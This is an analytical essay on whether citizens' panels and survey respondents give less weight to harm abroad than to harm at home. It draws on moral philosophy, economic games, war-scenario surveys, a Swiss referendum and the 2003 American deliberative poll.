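# Whether deliberating citizens discount harms to people in other countries

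## What it means to discount harm abroad

Governments and researchers sometimes ask a small group of randomly selected citizens to study a public question, discuss it and give a judgement. The members usually come from one country, but the policies and technologies they discuss often affect people in other countries, who take no part in the discussion. Climate policy and trade rules are examples. It is an open question whether such groups discount harm abroad, meaning that they give it less weight than the same harm at home, and whether discussion widens or narrows the gap.

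Suppose a country plans a nuclear reactor near its border. The reactor will replace coal plants in the interior, and over its lifetime the cleaner air will save ten of the country's own people. A serious accident is unlikely, but the wind blows towards the neighbouring country. Engineers multiply the death toll of each possible accident by its probability and arrive at two expected deaths at home and forty abroad. (A decision about an AI system that enriches one country and endangers mostly people in others would have the same shape.)

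Whether a citizen should approve the reactor depends on the *foreign weight*, w: how much a person counts one unit of harm to a foreigner, where the same harm to a compatriot counts as 1. At w = 1 the person has equal concern for both, and at w = 0 foreigners do not count at all. If lives are all that matters, the citizen approves when the lives saved at home exceed the lives lost at home plus w times the lives lost abroad:

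10 > 2 + 40w, which holds when w < 0.2.

Someone who counts a foreign death as half a domestic one discounts foreigners heavily but will still reject the reactor, because 2 + 20 is more than 10. Discounting changes the decision only when the weight w is low enough. A person's w can also vary. The same person may use one weight when their country would cause the harm and another when it could only relieve it, and for some harms w might exceed 1.

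*National parochialism* means treating people of one's own nation better than foreigners or strangers in the same situation, and a w below 1 is one form of it. *Cosmopolitan concern* is regard for people's interests that does not depend on their nationality. The philosopher Thomas Pogge explains in *Cosmopolitanism* that the word "cosmopolitan" comes from the Greek for "world" and "citizen".

Deliberation here means structured discussion in which people receive information, hear opposing reasons and then judge. It has two main formats. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, put them into moderated discussion with access to experts, and survey them again. This produces individual answers from before and after the discussion. In a *citizens' assembly*, randomly selected residents meet over several sessions and agree on recommendations, so the main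 result is a joint text. An assembly also has a remit, the question it is officially asked to answer, which can determine in advance whether members discuss people in other countries at all.

### Four reasons why a group may give foreign harm little weight

Suppose a panel of citizens approves the reactor. The vote alone does not show that they care little about the people downwind.

The members may not have known about the harm abroad. If the briefing booklet maps the fallout only as far as the border, they estimate that harm as zero instead of forty, and even a member who gives it full weight (w = 1) votes yes. The yes vote then results from the wrong estimate, whatever the value of w.

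They may have known and cared less. This is what most people would mean by discounting.

Panel members may also have thought that showing equal concern for people abroad was not their job. A member who gives to foreign charities in private life might still believe that a national panel exists to advise a national government, much as a lawyer works for a client. In that case, the low weight would come from the member's role, and the same person might give harm abroad more weight outside the panel.

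Harm abroad may also be discounted because nobody in the room speaks for the victims. The forty deaths are on page 60 of the booklet, but members talk about electricity bills and jobs because they and their neighbours live with those, and no one from downwind is there to bring up the deaths. A pure version of this problem appears in the work of John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who derived principles of international justice from an imagined agreement among representatives of peoples. He let only "liberal" and "decent" peoples send a representative. *"Assisting" the Global Poor* (Pogge, 2004) objects that everyone else's interests are therefore "discounted completely". This can happen even if none of the representatives dislikes outsiders.

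To tell these reasons apart, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time. To test for ignorance, the researcher could give the cross-border casualty figures to only some of the panels. If the figures alone change the vote, ignorance explains the difference. To test for lower concern, the researcher could ask fully informed people to choose privately, as individuals, between harms that differ only in the victims' nationality. A preference for sparing compatriots would then be a fair sign of lower concern for foreigners. To test the effect of the panel's role, the researcher could keep the people and the facts the same and change the remit from "What should our country do?" to "What would be best for everyone affected?" To test whether the absence of people from downwind matters, the researcher could include some of them in half of the panels.

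In that last comparison, the panels without foreigners would need the witness's facts in writing, so that the only difference is whether a foreigner is in the room. Members' own explanations may also be unreliable, since it is more comfortable to tell an interviewer "we were here to represent our country" than "I cared less about them".

The distinction matters in practice because a better booklet will inform a panel that doesn't know about harms abroad, but it will do little to sway one that has read every page and believes it has no duty to people in other countries.

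### Undervalued by what standard?

A panel *undervalues* foreign harm if it gives that harm less weight than it should, so judging whether a panel does this requires some view of the right weight. Philosophers disagree about what that weight is, though they disagree less about reactors than about charity.

The best-known case for equal weight is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute refugees. Singer starts from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He adds the principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A weaker version is enough for his argument, that we ought to prevent something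 *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy.

The principle applies wherever the child is. Singer grants that we may know better what a neighbour needs and may be better placed to provide it, but he thinks fast communication and expert relief workers have largely removed these practical advantages. He argues that ordinary morality differs from his principle because a society needs its members to obey rules against killing and stealing from one another, but can get along well if they ignore people outside it. In his view, this explains why people ignore outsiders but doesn't justify it.

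Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, remarked that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim about distance as such. The political theorist David Miller concedes the claim in *And Who is My Neighbour?*, but he distinguishes the pond from the famine by how responsibility falls on a particular person. The passer-by confronts the child directly and nobody else is around to help, whereas the famine victim and the potential donor are each one among millions, and nothing has assigned that victim to that donor.

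Singer had tried to answer this argument in advance by asking whether I am any less obliged to pull the child out of the pond if other people are standing around doing nothing. It seems absurd to say that I am. But another part of Miller's argument does not depend on how many people could help. He says that most responsibilities grow out of continuing relationships. For example, we owe a friend a lift to the airport in an emergency, but we do not owe one to a stranger who asks. In his view, a nation is also a continuing relationship, even though most of its members never meet, because they share memories and a culture and want to go on living together. Compatriots therefore owe one another things that they do not owe to humanity at large.

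Miller denies that foreigners' lives are worth less. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, a reply to the philosopher Nils Holtug, he imagines Ismail, a malnourished man in a refugee camp in Mogadishu. Ismail's condition is as bad as that of anyone else who is equally malnourished. But Miller thinks the strength of his own reason to send money depends on who caused the condition, whether others are likely to help, whether they have a special obligation to do so, and what else the money could do. So a person can believe that two lives have equal value and still act on a foreign weight, w, below 1. Because w describes how harm abroad counts in a decision, asking survey respondents only whether all lives are equal will not measure it.

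Miller's position is weakest in the step from friends to nations. He replies that shared nationality is a commitment people make to a group, expecting its members to return it, and that it supports democracy and social justice at home. That may be true, and it gives people a reason to sustain the commitment, but it does not settle how much people outside the group should have to bear for it.

### Harm and aid

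That question requires distinguishing harm from failure to aid. A country *harms* foreigners when it imposes a loss on them, and it fails to *aid* them when it does not relieve a loss it did not cause. The reactor is a case of harm, while refusing to pay for flood relief abroad is ordinarily a failure to aid.

Many philosophers who defend giving priority to compatriots defend it for aid. Miller describes the obligations we owe to people "simply by virtue of their humanity" as "mainly negative in character". We must not kill or injure foreigners, steal their resources, exploit them, or destroy the natural environment on which they depend. He recognises some positive duties abroad, for instance to people a state has made a promise to, to interpreters who served its army, and to those it has wronged, but he rejects a universal welfare state.

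Pogge builds his case on the same asymmetry. In *The bounds of nationalism* (1996), he argued that people may give priority to compatriots only within limits. A Carnegie Council discussion of his later book, *World Poverty and Human Rights*, describes the core of his view as the claim that obligations not to harm apply universally and are stronger than obligations to provide aid. He objects that Singer's pond example treats the citizens of rich countries as innocent bystanders, when their governments write the rules of world trade. He cites an estimate that rich countries' average tariffs on manufactured goods from poor countries were four times those on goods from other rich countries. If such rules keep people poor, the rich are doing harm, and they cannot justify it by saying that they may help their compatriots first.

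Mathias Risse, replying to Pogge, denies that the global order harms the poor at all and credits it with much of the improvement in human well-being over the last 200 years. Much of their disagreement concerns the baseline for measuring harm. Pogge compares the present order with a fairer one that governments could have chosen, while Risse looks at how much people's lives have improved under the present one. The reactor case doesn't raise this problem, because without the reactor the forty people would be alive.

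The political theorist Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) offers the most useful test of the claim that special duties may let us aid compatriots first but do not let us harm foreigners more readily. Goodin took established legal principles as a rough guide to settled moral ones and compared how states may treat citizens and foreigners. If shared nationality simply made every duty stronger, states would have to be more careful about harming their own people than about harming others. He found that they must be more careful about harming foreigners. A state may dam a river to the disadvantage of its own citizens downstream, or let factories emit fumes that injure them, but it may not do either to people across a border. In his nuclear example, American law capped what reactor operators could owe for an accident at $560 million, but international law would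 not have accepted that cap against claims from Canada after a Chernobyl-like accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit. For harms of this kind, the law in effect sets w above 1.

One explanation is that compatriots share in the benefits of the arrangements that sometimes hurt them, whereas foreigners harmed by the same arrangements, for example by smoke that drifts across a border, do not. Goodin thinks this explanation is incomplete, since states protect severely disabled citizens who will never contribute more than they receive and exclude guest workers who do contribute more than they receive. He instead sees special duties as general duties that we have divided up for efficiency, in the way that a beach appoints a lifeguard. Each state looks after its own citizens as a sensible way of protecting everyone. When a person has no competent protector, all states share the duty to protect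 that person.

On Goodin's account, the panel member who says that her role is to serve her country has a point when the question is whether to aid foreigners whose own state can provide that aid, but not when her own country would harm them.

One reservation is that the legal rules Goodin collected may owe as much to sovereign states protecting themselves from one another as to anyone's considered moral views. Another is that many people think a state at war may favour its own citizens even when deciding whom to endanger. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that a relationship can justify partiality only for certain goods or in certain settings, and uses this idea to answer an objection to national partiality in war. So one can accept that compatriot priority has a limited scope and still dispute whether the limit falls exactly between aid and harm.

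Outside war, however, the two camps nearly agree about imposed harm. Singer's principle sets w = 1 in all cases. Miller and Pogge allow a lower weight for aid, but their arguments don't justify discounting injuries that a country inflicts. A panel that approves the reactor because it counts each foreign death as a tenth of a domestic one undervalues foreign harm by either standard. A panel that votes for hospitals at home over hospitals abroad may be undervaluing foreign harm, but only by Singer's standard.

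A strict duty not to harm can also demand *more* than equal weight. Suppose the reactor would kill two people at home and four abroad. Equal weighting would permit it, since six deaths are fewer than ten. A strict duty could still forbid it, because four foreigners would die for a benefit that goes entirely to others. However, a ban on imposing any risk across a border would ground every aircraft. Miller's list of duties gives no figure for how small a risk must be before a country may impose it, so a panel would have to work that out itself.

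It is sometimes unclear whether a decision harms foreigners or only fails to protect them. If a private company builds the reactor and the panel is asked only whether to tighten the rules, a member could say that voting no only fails to protect foreigners. Goodin's factory example suggests that it would harm them, because the state in that example does wrong by *allowing* the fumes to cross the border.

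### What the available measures can and cannot reveal

Researchers have four kinds of partial evidence about w, but no study has measured it directly by asking a panel to deliberate about a real reactor.

In economic games, people must make a sacrifice to cooperate, and researchers vary the partner. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 participants play a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted not to. The partner was from the player's own nation, from another nation, or of unknown nationality. Since only the partner changes, a gap in cooperation is good evidence of parochialism. The gap can't be converted into a value of w, because people may cooperate less with foreigners if they expect less cooperation from them. The game also tests whether people will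 confer a benefit, which is little evidence of whether they would inflict a loss.

Questions about trading off lives come closest to putting a number on the discount. A survey asks how many foreigners a programme would have to save to be as good as one that saves a single compatriot, and someone who answers "five" has a w of 0.2. But respondents give up nothing by answering, and many will know which answer sounds decent. The usual question is also about rescue, where Miller openly defends a preference for compatriots. He thinks a Swede may pull a fellow Swede out of the water first. To measure how people discount imposed harm, the survey would have to ask how many foreign deaths they would accept as a side effect of saving a compatriot.

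Surveys before and after deliberation show whether views changed. A control group of comparable people who answer the same questions but don't deliberate helps to rule out the possibility that the news changed everyone's views. Even then, the effects of the briefing, the experts and the discussion are hard to separate because participants receive all three together. An answer can also change without any change in w, the weight a participant gives to harm abroad. For example, a participant who learns that a foreign programme costs less than she had thought may come to support it while caring about foreigners no more than before.

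An assembly's recommendations show what the group was prepared to endorse, which matters in politics, but they give at most a bound on w. If members believed the engineers' figures and considered only lives, approving the reactor implies a w below 0.2, and rejecting it implies a w above 0.2. A text that never mentions foreigners is even harder to interpret, because any of the four reasons for giving them little weight would lead to the same omission.

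Much of the existing evidence concerns foreign aid, but support for aid is an imperfect measure of regard for foreigners. Singer uses aid in roughly this way when he compares Britain's £14.75 million for the refugees with the cost of the Concorde airliner and concludes that the government valued the aircraft more than thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives. But an aid budget also reflects what people think their government is for, whether they believe the money will arrive, and whom they hold responsible. A voter who agrees with Miller could oppose a larger aid budget and still reject the reactor outright, while another could gladly raise the budget and approve the reactor as well, perhaps feeling that the country had already been generous.

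## How people weigh foreigners before any deliberation

People already have attitudes to foreigners when they join a citizens' panel, so researchers have to judge any effect of discussion against those attitudes.

### A game played in 42 nations

The broadest evidence is the prisoner's dilemma that Romano and colleagues ran online in December 2018. They gave each player 10 units and asked how many to pass to a partner, who faced the same choice. Every unit passed doubled in value. If both players kept everything, each would end with 10, and if both gave everything, each would end with 20. But if one kept everything while the other gave everything, the first would end with 30 and the other with nothing. A purely selfish player would therefore keep all 10 units whatever the partner did.

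Each participant made twelve of these choices, always with a new partner: four with compatriots, four with people from other nations, and four with strangers of unknown nationality. One unit was worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average local wage. The money was mostly hypothetical, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers paid some participants real money and found the same amount of favouritism.

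On average, players gave away about 41% of their units. They gave more to compatriots than to everyone else in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 of them. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.22, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual choices vary. If transfers followed a bell curve, a randomly picked transfer to a compatriot would be larger than one to someone else about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

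Nations differed little in how much their people favoured compatriots. The effect ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, and neither the rule of law nor religiosity explained the differences. People did not favour compatriots more in countries that were culturally further from the others. Individuals within a nation varied about ten times as much as nations did. This suggests that how much a citizens' panel favours compatriots depends more on who its members are than on which country it is in.

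It is harder to identify those individuals. Favouritism was slightly weaker among women and among people with more education. *Political ideology, cooperation and national parochialism across 42 nations* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) used the same data to compare liberals with conservatives. Conservatives favoured compatriots more, but the correlation was only 0.02 and was significant in six nations. A panel that recruited too many liberals would probably not play this game very differently.

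The researchers also tested whether people favour compatriots to look good. For half of the choices, they told players that their decision would appear on a website under a nickname. Players then gave more to everyone, and the gap between compatriots and others stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that favouritism is mainly a way to earn a reputation within one's own group. But the experiment is a weak test of behaviour in an assembly, where members speak under their own names to a room full of compatriots.

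Players gave more to compatriots than to people whose nationality they did not know, but they gave foreigners about as much as they gave to those strangers. This suggests that they wanted to favour compatriots rather than disadvantage foreigners.

Even if players expected the same from every partner, the gap in what they give would not measure w. Suppose a player values a unit held by a compatriot at 0.9 of a unit she holds herself, and her w is 0.6. A unit held by a foreigner is then worth 0.54 to her. Units double when passed on, so giving one to a foreigner is worth 1.08 to her, slightly more than keeping it. She therefore gives all 10 units whether her partner is a compatriot or a foreigner, and the game shows no favouritism even though she discounts foreigners by 40%.

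Another player is less generous in general. He counts a compatriot's unit as 0.52 of his own, and his w is 0.95. Keeping a unit is worth 1 to him, while passing it on is worth 1.04 if the partner is a compatriot and 0.988 if the partner is a foreigner, so he gives compatriots everything and foreigners nothing. He looks like an extreme nationalist, although he weighs foreigners almost as much as compatriots. Real players are not this mechanical, but the gap between what they give compatriots and what they give foreigners still depends on their general generosity as well as on w.

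Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their game is a poor way to study harm and suggest that future studies let players impose costs on foreigners.

### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

Survey experiments about war ask people to decide whether to harm foreigners. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) tried to recreate President Truman's 1945 choice by asking Americans to choose between the lives of American soldiers and those of Iranian civilians. In July 2015, respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American warship after the United States imposes sanctions. Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to Tehran or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war (Stanford News, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, 2017).

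Respondents chose between a bombing and a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. According to a summary in The Journalist's Resource, the study surveyed 780 adults and described three versions of the bombing: a nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that kills 2 million, and a conventional attack that kills 100,000. When the bombing would kill 100,000, 56% of respondents preferred it to the ground war if it was nuclear, and 67% if it was conventional. When the nuclear strike would kill 2 million, just under 48% preferred it and 52.3% preferred the ground war.

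News coverage often led with a higher figure, that about 60% of Americans would *approve* of killing 2 million Iranians. That figure comes from a separate question, and some respondents would evidently have approved of a strike they would not have chosen themselves.

If only deaths matter, someone who prefers killing 100,000 Iranians to losing 20,000 American soldiers must have a w below 0.2, the same threshold as in the reactor example. If they would still prefer this with 2 million Iranians killed, their w would have to be below 0.01, meaning they count each Iranian death as less than a hundredth of an American one.

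Support for an attack depends on more than the number of deaths. The conventional and nuclear attacks each kill 100,000 people, yet support for them differs by 11 percentage points. The Iranians in the story are also enemies, not only foreigners. According to Stanford News, a large majority of those who favoured a nuclear strike held the Iranian people partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. A respondent who thinks this way about Iranians might still refuse to let a reactor endanger a friendly neighbouring country.

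Some of that hostility is absent in a survey about Afghanistan, because the civilians did not belong to a state that had attacked America. OpenGlobalRights describes the choice given to respondents: American forces could use artillery, which would kill 200 Afghan civilians, or fight from house to house and lose more of their own soldiers. When artillery would spare 5 soldiers, 50.5% of respondents preferred to fight from house to house, but when it would spare 50, nearly three-quarters preferred artillery. *Not Just a War Theory*, a study of American opinion on ethics in combat, also finds that most Americans would risk some soldiers to prevent a larger number of civilian deaths abroad, though they heavily favor the soldiers.

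*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extended the Iran experiment with 2,957 American volunteers, surveyed online in autumn 2024. The researchers varied the expected number of American deaths from 100 to 40,000 and set the number of Iranians killed by the nuclear strike at either 100,000 or 2 million. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. Its third column gives the maximum w for someone who chooses the strike and cares only about the number of deaths.

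| The strike kills | It spares | Ceiling on w | Share who prefer the strike | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Iranians (nuclear) | 20,000 soldiers | 0.2 | 56% | Sagan and Valentino |
| 100,000 Iranians (conventional) | 20,000 soldiers | 0.2 | 67% | Sagan and Valentino |
| 2 million Iranians (nuclear) | 20,000 soldiers | 0.01 | about 48% | Sagan and Valentino |
| 200 Afghans (artillery) | 50 soldiers | 0.25 | nearly 75% | OpenGlobalRights |
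| 200 Afghans (artillery) | 5 soldiers | 0.025 | about 50% | OpenGlobalRights |
| 100,000 Iranians (nuclear) | 40,000 soldiers | 0.4 | 50% | *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* |
| 2 million Iranians (nuclear) | 40,000 soldiers | 0.02 | 36% | *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* |

Within each study, fewer people choose the strike when the ceiling on w is lower, as expected if they weigh lives at all. But support falls far less than the ceiling does. In the 2024 survey, more than 20% of respondents preferred the strike even when it would spare only 100 soldiers. Since the strike would kill 2 million Iranians, that choice implies a w below 1 in 20,000.

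I doubt that a fifth of Americans weigh foreigners that way, partly because of the responses to one version of the survey. It left out American deaths and mentioned only political tension and public opposition to the war, yet about one respondent in seven still chose the bomb.

 They cannot have been trading Iranian lives for soldiers' lives, because the story gave them no soldiers' lives to save.

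A wish to punish explains part of this. The researchers asked about eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who held five or more of them were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who held one or none. Protectiveness explains another part. Women chose the strike more often than men whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, but less often when it gave no number. Protectiveness also fits the results of Romano and colleagues' game, where people favoured compatriots without trying to hurt foreigners. Both motives affect choices in the war scenarios, but only protectiveness would also apply to decisions about a reactor.

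### Disputes about the Iran experiment

Critics of the 2015 survey objected that it forced people to choose between two terrible options. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key part of the survey with changes. According to UMass Amherst, when respondents could answer in their own words, most rejected both the bombing and the ground war and wanted to negotiate, withdraw or attack military targets instead. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, and respondents asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to approve of the strike.

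The original survey partly supports this criticism. When Sagan and Valentino offered respondents a diplomatic settlement that would leave Iran's supreme leader in place without political power, about as many chose it as chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000.

Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) go further in *Breaking Bad?*, arguing that such surveys can create some of the support they measure. They found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened respondents' understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations, and that telling people about earlier results could inflate support.

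In their reply, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino restate that their conclusion applies when Americans have been provoked and can save soldiers' lives. The two positions are closer than they sound, because most people can sincerely believe that attacking civilians is wrong, and many of them can still give up that belief when a scenario offers no other way to save their own side. Unlike a survey respondent, a citizens' panel can ask whether a third option exists, if its remit allows.

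Americans are not unusual in this. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino 2022) reports a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians and the British the least, with the French and Americans in between. In all four countries, support fell as civilian deaths rose. People with a stronger preference for compatriots over foreign civilians also tended to be more hawkish, which is some evidence that the surveys pick up differences in w.

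It may also matter which foreigners are at risk. In a 2024 abstract reprinted by National Affairs, Joshua Schwartz proposes that people favour allied and partner countries because they see them as part of their own group. He studies how the public judges nuclear strikes *by* other countries, so his proposal is not directly about victims. But if people also favour victims from allied and partner countries, a single value of w for all foreigners would be too simple.

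### Support for people abroad when it has a cost

Outside war, people in rich countries often sound much more generous. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a survey of 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States. The researchers described a plan to cap global carbon emissions, sell emission permits, and use the money to pay every adult in the world the same basic income. Most people in rich countries would lose money under it, and the researchers told respondents so. Three-quarters of the Europeans and more than half of the Americans still supported it.

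Respondents might have said yes to look good. To check, the researchers used a list experiment, in which people report only how many policies on a list they support, not which ones. They found no sign that people were exaggerating their support. So people can support the plan despite a stated cost, at least in a survey, but this doesn't show that they would actually pay. Respondents would also benefit from a cooler climate themselves, so a person with a fairly low w could reasonably support the plan.

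On 29 November 2020 the Swiss voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, which would have made companies based in Switzerland liable for human-rights abuses and environmental damage by firms they control abroad. Victims could have sued in Swiss courts, and a parent company could have escaped liability by proving it had taken due care.

Supporters argued that a company that poisons a river abroad should pay for the damage, as it would at home. The government and the main business associations opposed the initiative, saying it would expose careful companies to lawsuits, make Swiss courts judge events in other countries, and drive investment out of poor countries. Parliament had also prepared a milder law, with reporting duties and checks on child labour and conflict minerals, to take effect if the initiative failed.

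The initiative won 50.7% of the popular vote but failed because a constitutional amendment in Switzerland also needs a majority of the cantons, and most of them voted no.

This vote is better evidence about imposed harm than any aid budget, because voters were deciding whether Swiss companies should answer for injuries they cause. Half of them accepted some risk to the national economy to protect people who had no vote. Those who voted no did not necessarily care less about these people. They could have given them equal weight (w = 1) and still voted no because they believed that companies would leave poor countries or that the milder law would do enough.

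### Concern grows too slowly with the number of victims

Across all versions of the 2024 Iran survey, support for a strike fell only from 31.6% to 27.6% when it killed twenty times as many civilians. The strike would have lost most of its support if people multiplied the value of a life by the number of lives. Psychologists use the term *psychic numbing* for this pattern, in which people's feelings grow much more slowly than the number of victims, and sometimes not at all.

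People also grow numb to the deaths of compatriots as the toll rises. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, respondents were more supportive of a strike that cut American soldiers' deaths from 8,000 to zero than of one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 lives. Part of the appeal may be that no soldiers die in the first case, but the result is also what one would expect if each additional death moves people less than the one before.

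This changes what the war surveys imply about w. Suppose that a person's concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths, so that a hundred times as many deaths matter only ten times as much. Someone who would rather kill 2 million Iranians than lose 20,000 soldiers then has a w below 0.1, instead of below 0.01 as simple counting implies. Some of the apparent contempt for foreigners may be a general difficulty with large numbers, which affects foreigners more here because more of the victims are foreign.

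People's answers can stay the same as the death toll rises because of principle rather than numbing. A person who believes that attacking civilians is always wrong will reject both a strike that kills 100,000 and one that kills 2 million, so her answers look just as insensitive to numbers as those of someone who supports both strikes.

A related finding, that people donate more to one identified victim than to victims described by statistics, has not held up well. Many writers had used it to explain why large disasters move people so little. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated a well-known version of the experiment with a larger sample and found no such effect. This result does not refute psychic numbing, but it is a reason for caution about explanations that rest on a single striking experiment.

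People handle large numbers better when they can compare them. Later in the 2024 survey, the researchers showed everyone both bombs alongside the ground war. Among respondents who had first seen only the bomb that would kill 2 million people, support for that bomb fell from 27.6% to 5.1%. Yet total support for a nuclear strike in this group rose to 40.0%, because many people, including 169 who had originally preferred the ground war, now found the smaller bomb attractive by comparison.

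Responses barely changed among people who had read about the smaller bomb first, and 32.2% of them chose a strike. By then both groups had seen the same three options and death tolls, and the remaining gap of almost eight percentage points came from which bomb they had read about first.

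## Deliberative polls: the American poll of 2003 and the pattern across other polls

If reading about one bomb before another can move answers by almost eight percentage points, a weekend of briefings and argument might move them much further. The best-known sign that such a weekend can shift opinion in favour of foreigners comes from a deliberative poll in Philadelphia in January 2003, about two months before the United States invaded Iraq.

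### The weekend in Philadelphia

The poll was part of a television project called *By the People: America in the World*. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised deliberative polling, ran it with a television producer, two colleagues and the National Issues Forums, a network that organises public discussions. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) reports that the 343 participants were a random sample of American citizens and matched the adult population in age, education, race, religion and several other respects.

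Before travelling, each participant answered questions in a 40-minute telephone interview about terrorism, weapons, human rights, foreign aid, trade and the environment. The organisers then sent them briefing materials with arguments on several sides. From 10 to 12 January the participants met in small groups with trained moderators, and between meetings they put their groups' questions to panels of experts and officials. On the last day they answered the interview questions again.

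Support for spending more on foreign aid rose from 20% to 53%. The share who wanted to deal with problems at home before world hunger fell from 53% to 29%, and the share who wanted to deal with them before the global AIDS epidemic fell from 50% to 20%. At first 63% of participants disagreed that the country would be better off if it "just stayed home" and ignored problems elsewhere, and by Sunday 86% did.

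Participants also gave higher priority to their own country's interests. Online NewsHour's *Shifts in Public Opinion During the Deliberative Poll* (2003) lists the statistically significant changes. The share giving high priority to helping US business abroad rose from 45% to 58%, more than the shares for aiding poor countries (79% to 86%) or protecting human rights (71% to 81%), although those two had less room to rise. The shares for preventing the spread of weapons and fighting terrorism also rose.

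So the participants did not simply transfer concern from Americans to foreigners. They may have come to think that foreign affairs in general mattered more, and because they rated each goal separately, they could raise every rating without giving anything up. The questions about hunger and AIDS are more informative about w, because participants had to say whether the United States, "as a global leader", should spend more on the problem abroad or concentrate on problems at home first. The quoted phrase encourages people to answer with that role in mind. The wording was the same before and after, so it can't explain the change by itself, but a weekend spent discussing America's place in the world may have made the role more appealing.

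The questions about Iraq came closer to imposed harm. By the end, 87% of participants ranked Iraq as a threat, compared with 74% of a control group. But only 37% of participants would have supported an invasion on evidence that convinced the United States but not the UN Security Council, compared with 46% of the control group. If the evidence convinced both, support was 77% among participants and 73% in the control group. These results seem to reflect a wish for international approval more than a change in how people weighed Iraqi lives. The questions did not ask participants to weigh Iraqi lives against American ones.

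### Which changes have a control comparison

Newspapers and television covered Iraq heavily that winter, so some opinions could have changed without the poll. Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar (2004), in *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy*, compared the participants with people who had not deliberated. The Philadelphia control group was a separate random sample that researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed once, around the end of the weekend. It did not answer every question, and there is no control figure for the rise in support for aid from 20% to 53%.

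A parallel online poll helps fill the gap. Its 280 participants used the same briefing materials and talked by voice in 15 moderated groups, for an hour twice a week. The organisers gave computers to people who had none. Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* reports that the share giving priority to food and medical help for poor countries rose from 51% to 67%, and the share giving priority to reducing world poverty rose from 50% to 60%. An online control group answered the questionnaire before and after but did not deliberate. The Stanford article gives the group's size as 303, while Luskin and colleagues' later paper gives 219.

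The table shows results from Luskin and colleagues, who scored every attitude from 0 to 1. "Lead" is how far participants scored above the control group at the end.

| Attitude | Philadelphia: change | Philadelphia: lead | Online: change | Online: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend more on foreign aid | 0.246 | no figure | 0.098 | 0.125 |
| Fight poverty and disease abroad | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
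| Protect human rights abroad | 0.026 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Reject "just stayed home" | 0.105 | 0.167 | 0.019 (not significant) | 0.036 (not significant) |

The second row combines several questions, including the two about hunger and AIDS. The Philadelphia comparison with the control group uses only the questions that both groups answered, so it has no separate control figures for the hunger and AIDS questions.

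On two of the Philadelphia attitudes, participants' final lead over the control group was larger than their change over the weekend. On "just stayed home", participants started at 0.744, above the control group's final score of 0.682. More than a third of their final lead on that question existed before they deliberated, as did more than half of their lead on human rights. People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing foreign policy may be more outward-looking to begin with, even if they match the country in age and education. The two surveys may also have differed in some other way that affected the answers.

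The online figures have less of this problem because the online participants began close to where their control group ended. They are good evidence that deliberation raised support for aid and for fighting poverty, though the effect seems modest. An increase of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is far from the large shift in opinion that the Philadelphia percentages suggest.

### Did corrected facts do the work?

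Americans are known for overestimating how much their government spends on foreign aid. Before the Philadelphia weekend, only 19% of participants knew that foreign aid makes up less than 1% of the federal budget; afterwards, 64% did. Brady and colleagues directly link this gain in knowledge to the new support for aid.

If they are right, the aid result is weak evidence about w. A participant who thinks that aid should take 5% of the budget would ask for a cut if she believed that it took 20%. She would ask for an increase once she learned that it took less than 5%, though she would still want the same amount of aid.

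Experiments that corrected the figure without any discussion support part of this explanation. For *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the American political scientist Martin Gilens told some survey respondents that aid took less than one cent of every dollar the government spent. They were less likely to want aid cut than respondents who had not heard this. Scotto and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States and Britain for *We Spend How Much?* (2017). Describing aid as a percentage of the national budget also reduced support for cuts, but many people still opposed aid.

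The Philadelphia poll produced a majority for an increase, which goes beyond wanting fewer cuts. With "reduce" scored as 0, "keep the same" as 0.5 and "increase" as 1, the average score rose from 0.478 to 0.724. Together with the published shares for "increase", these averages imply that the share wanting cuts fell from roughly a quarter of the sample to about a tenth. Many participants must therefore have moved from wanting the same amount to wanting more. A corrected figure could also explain this shift, but the experiments do not show that it would be enough.

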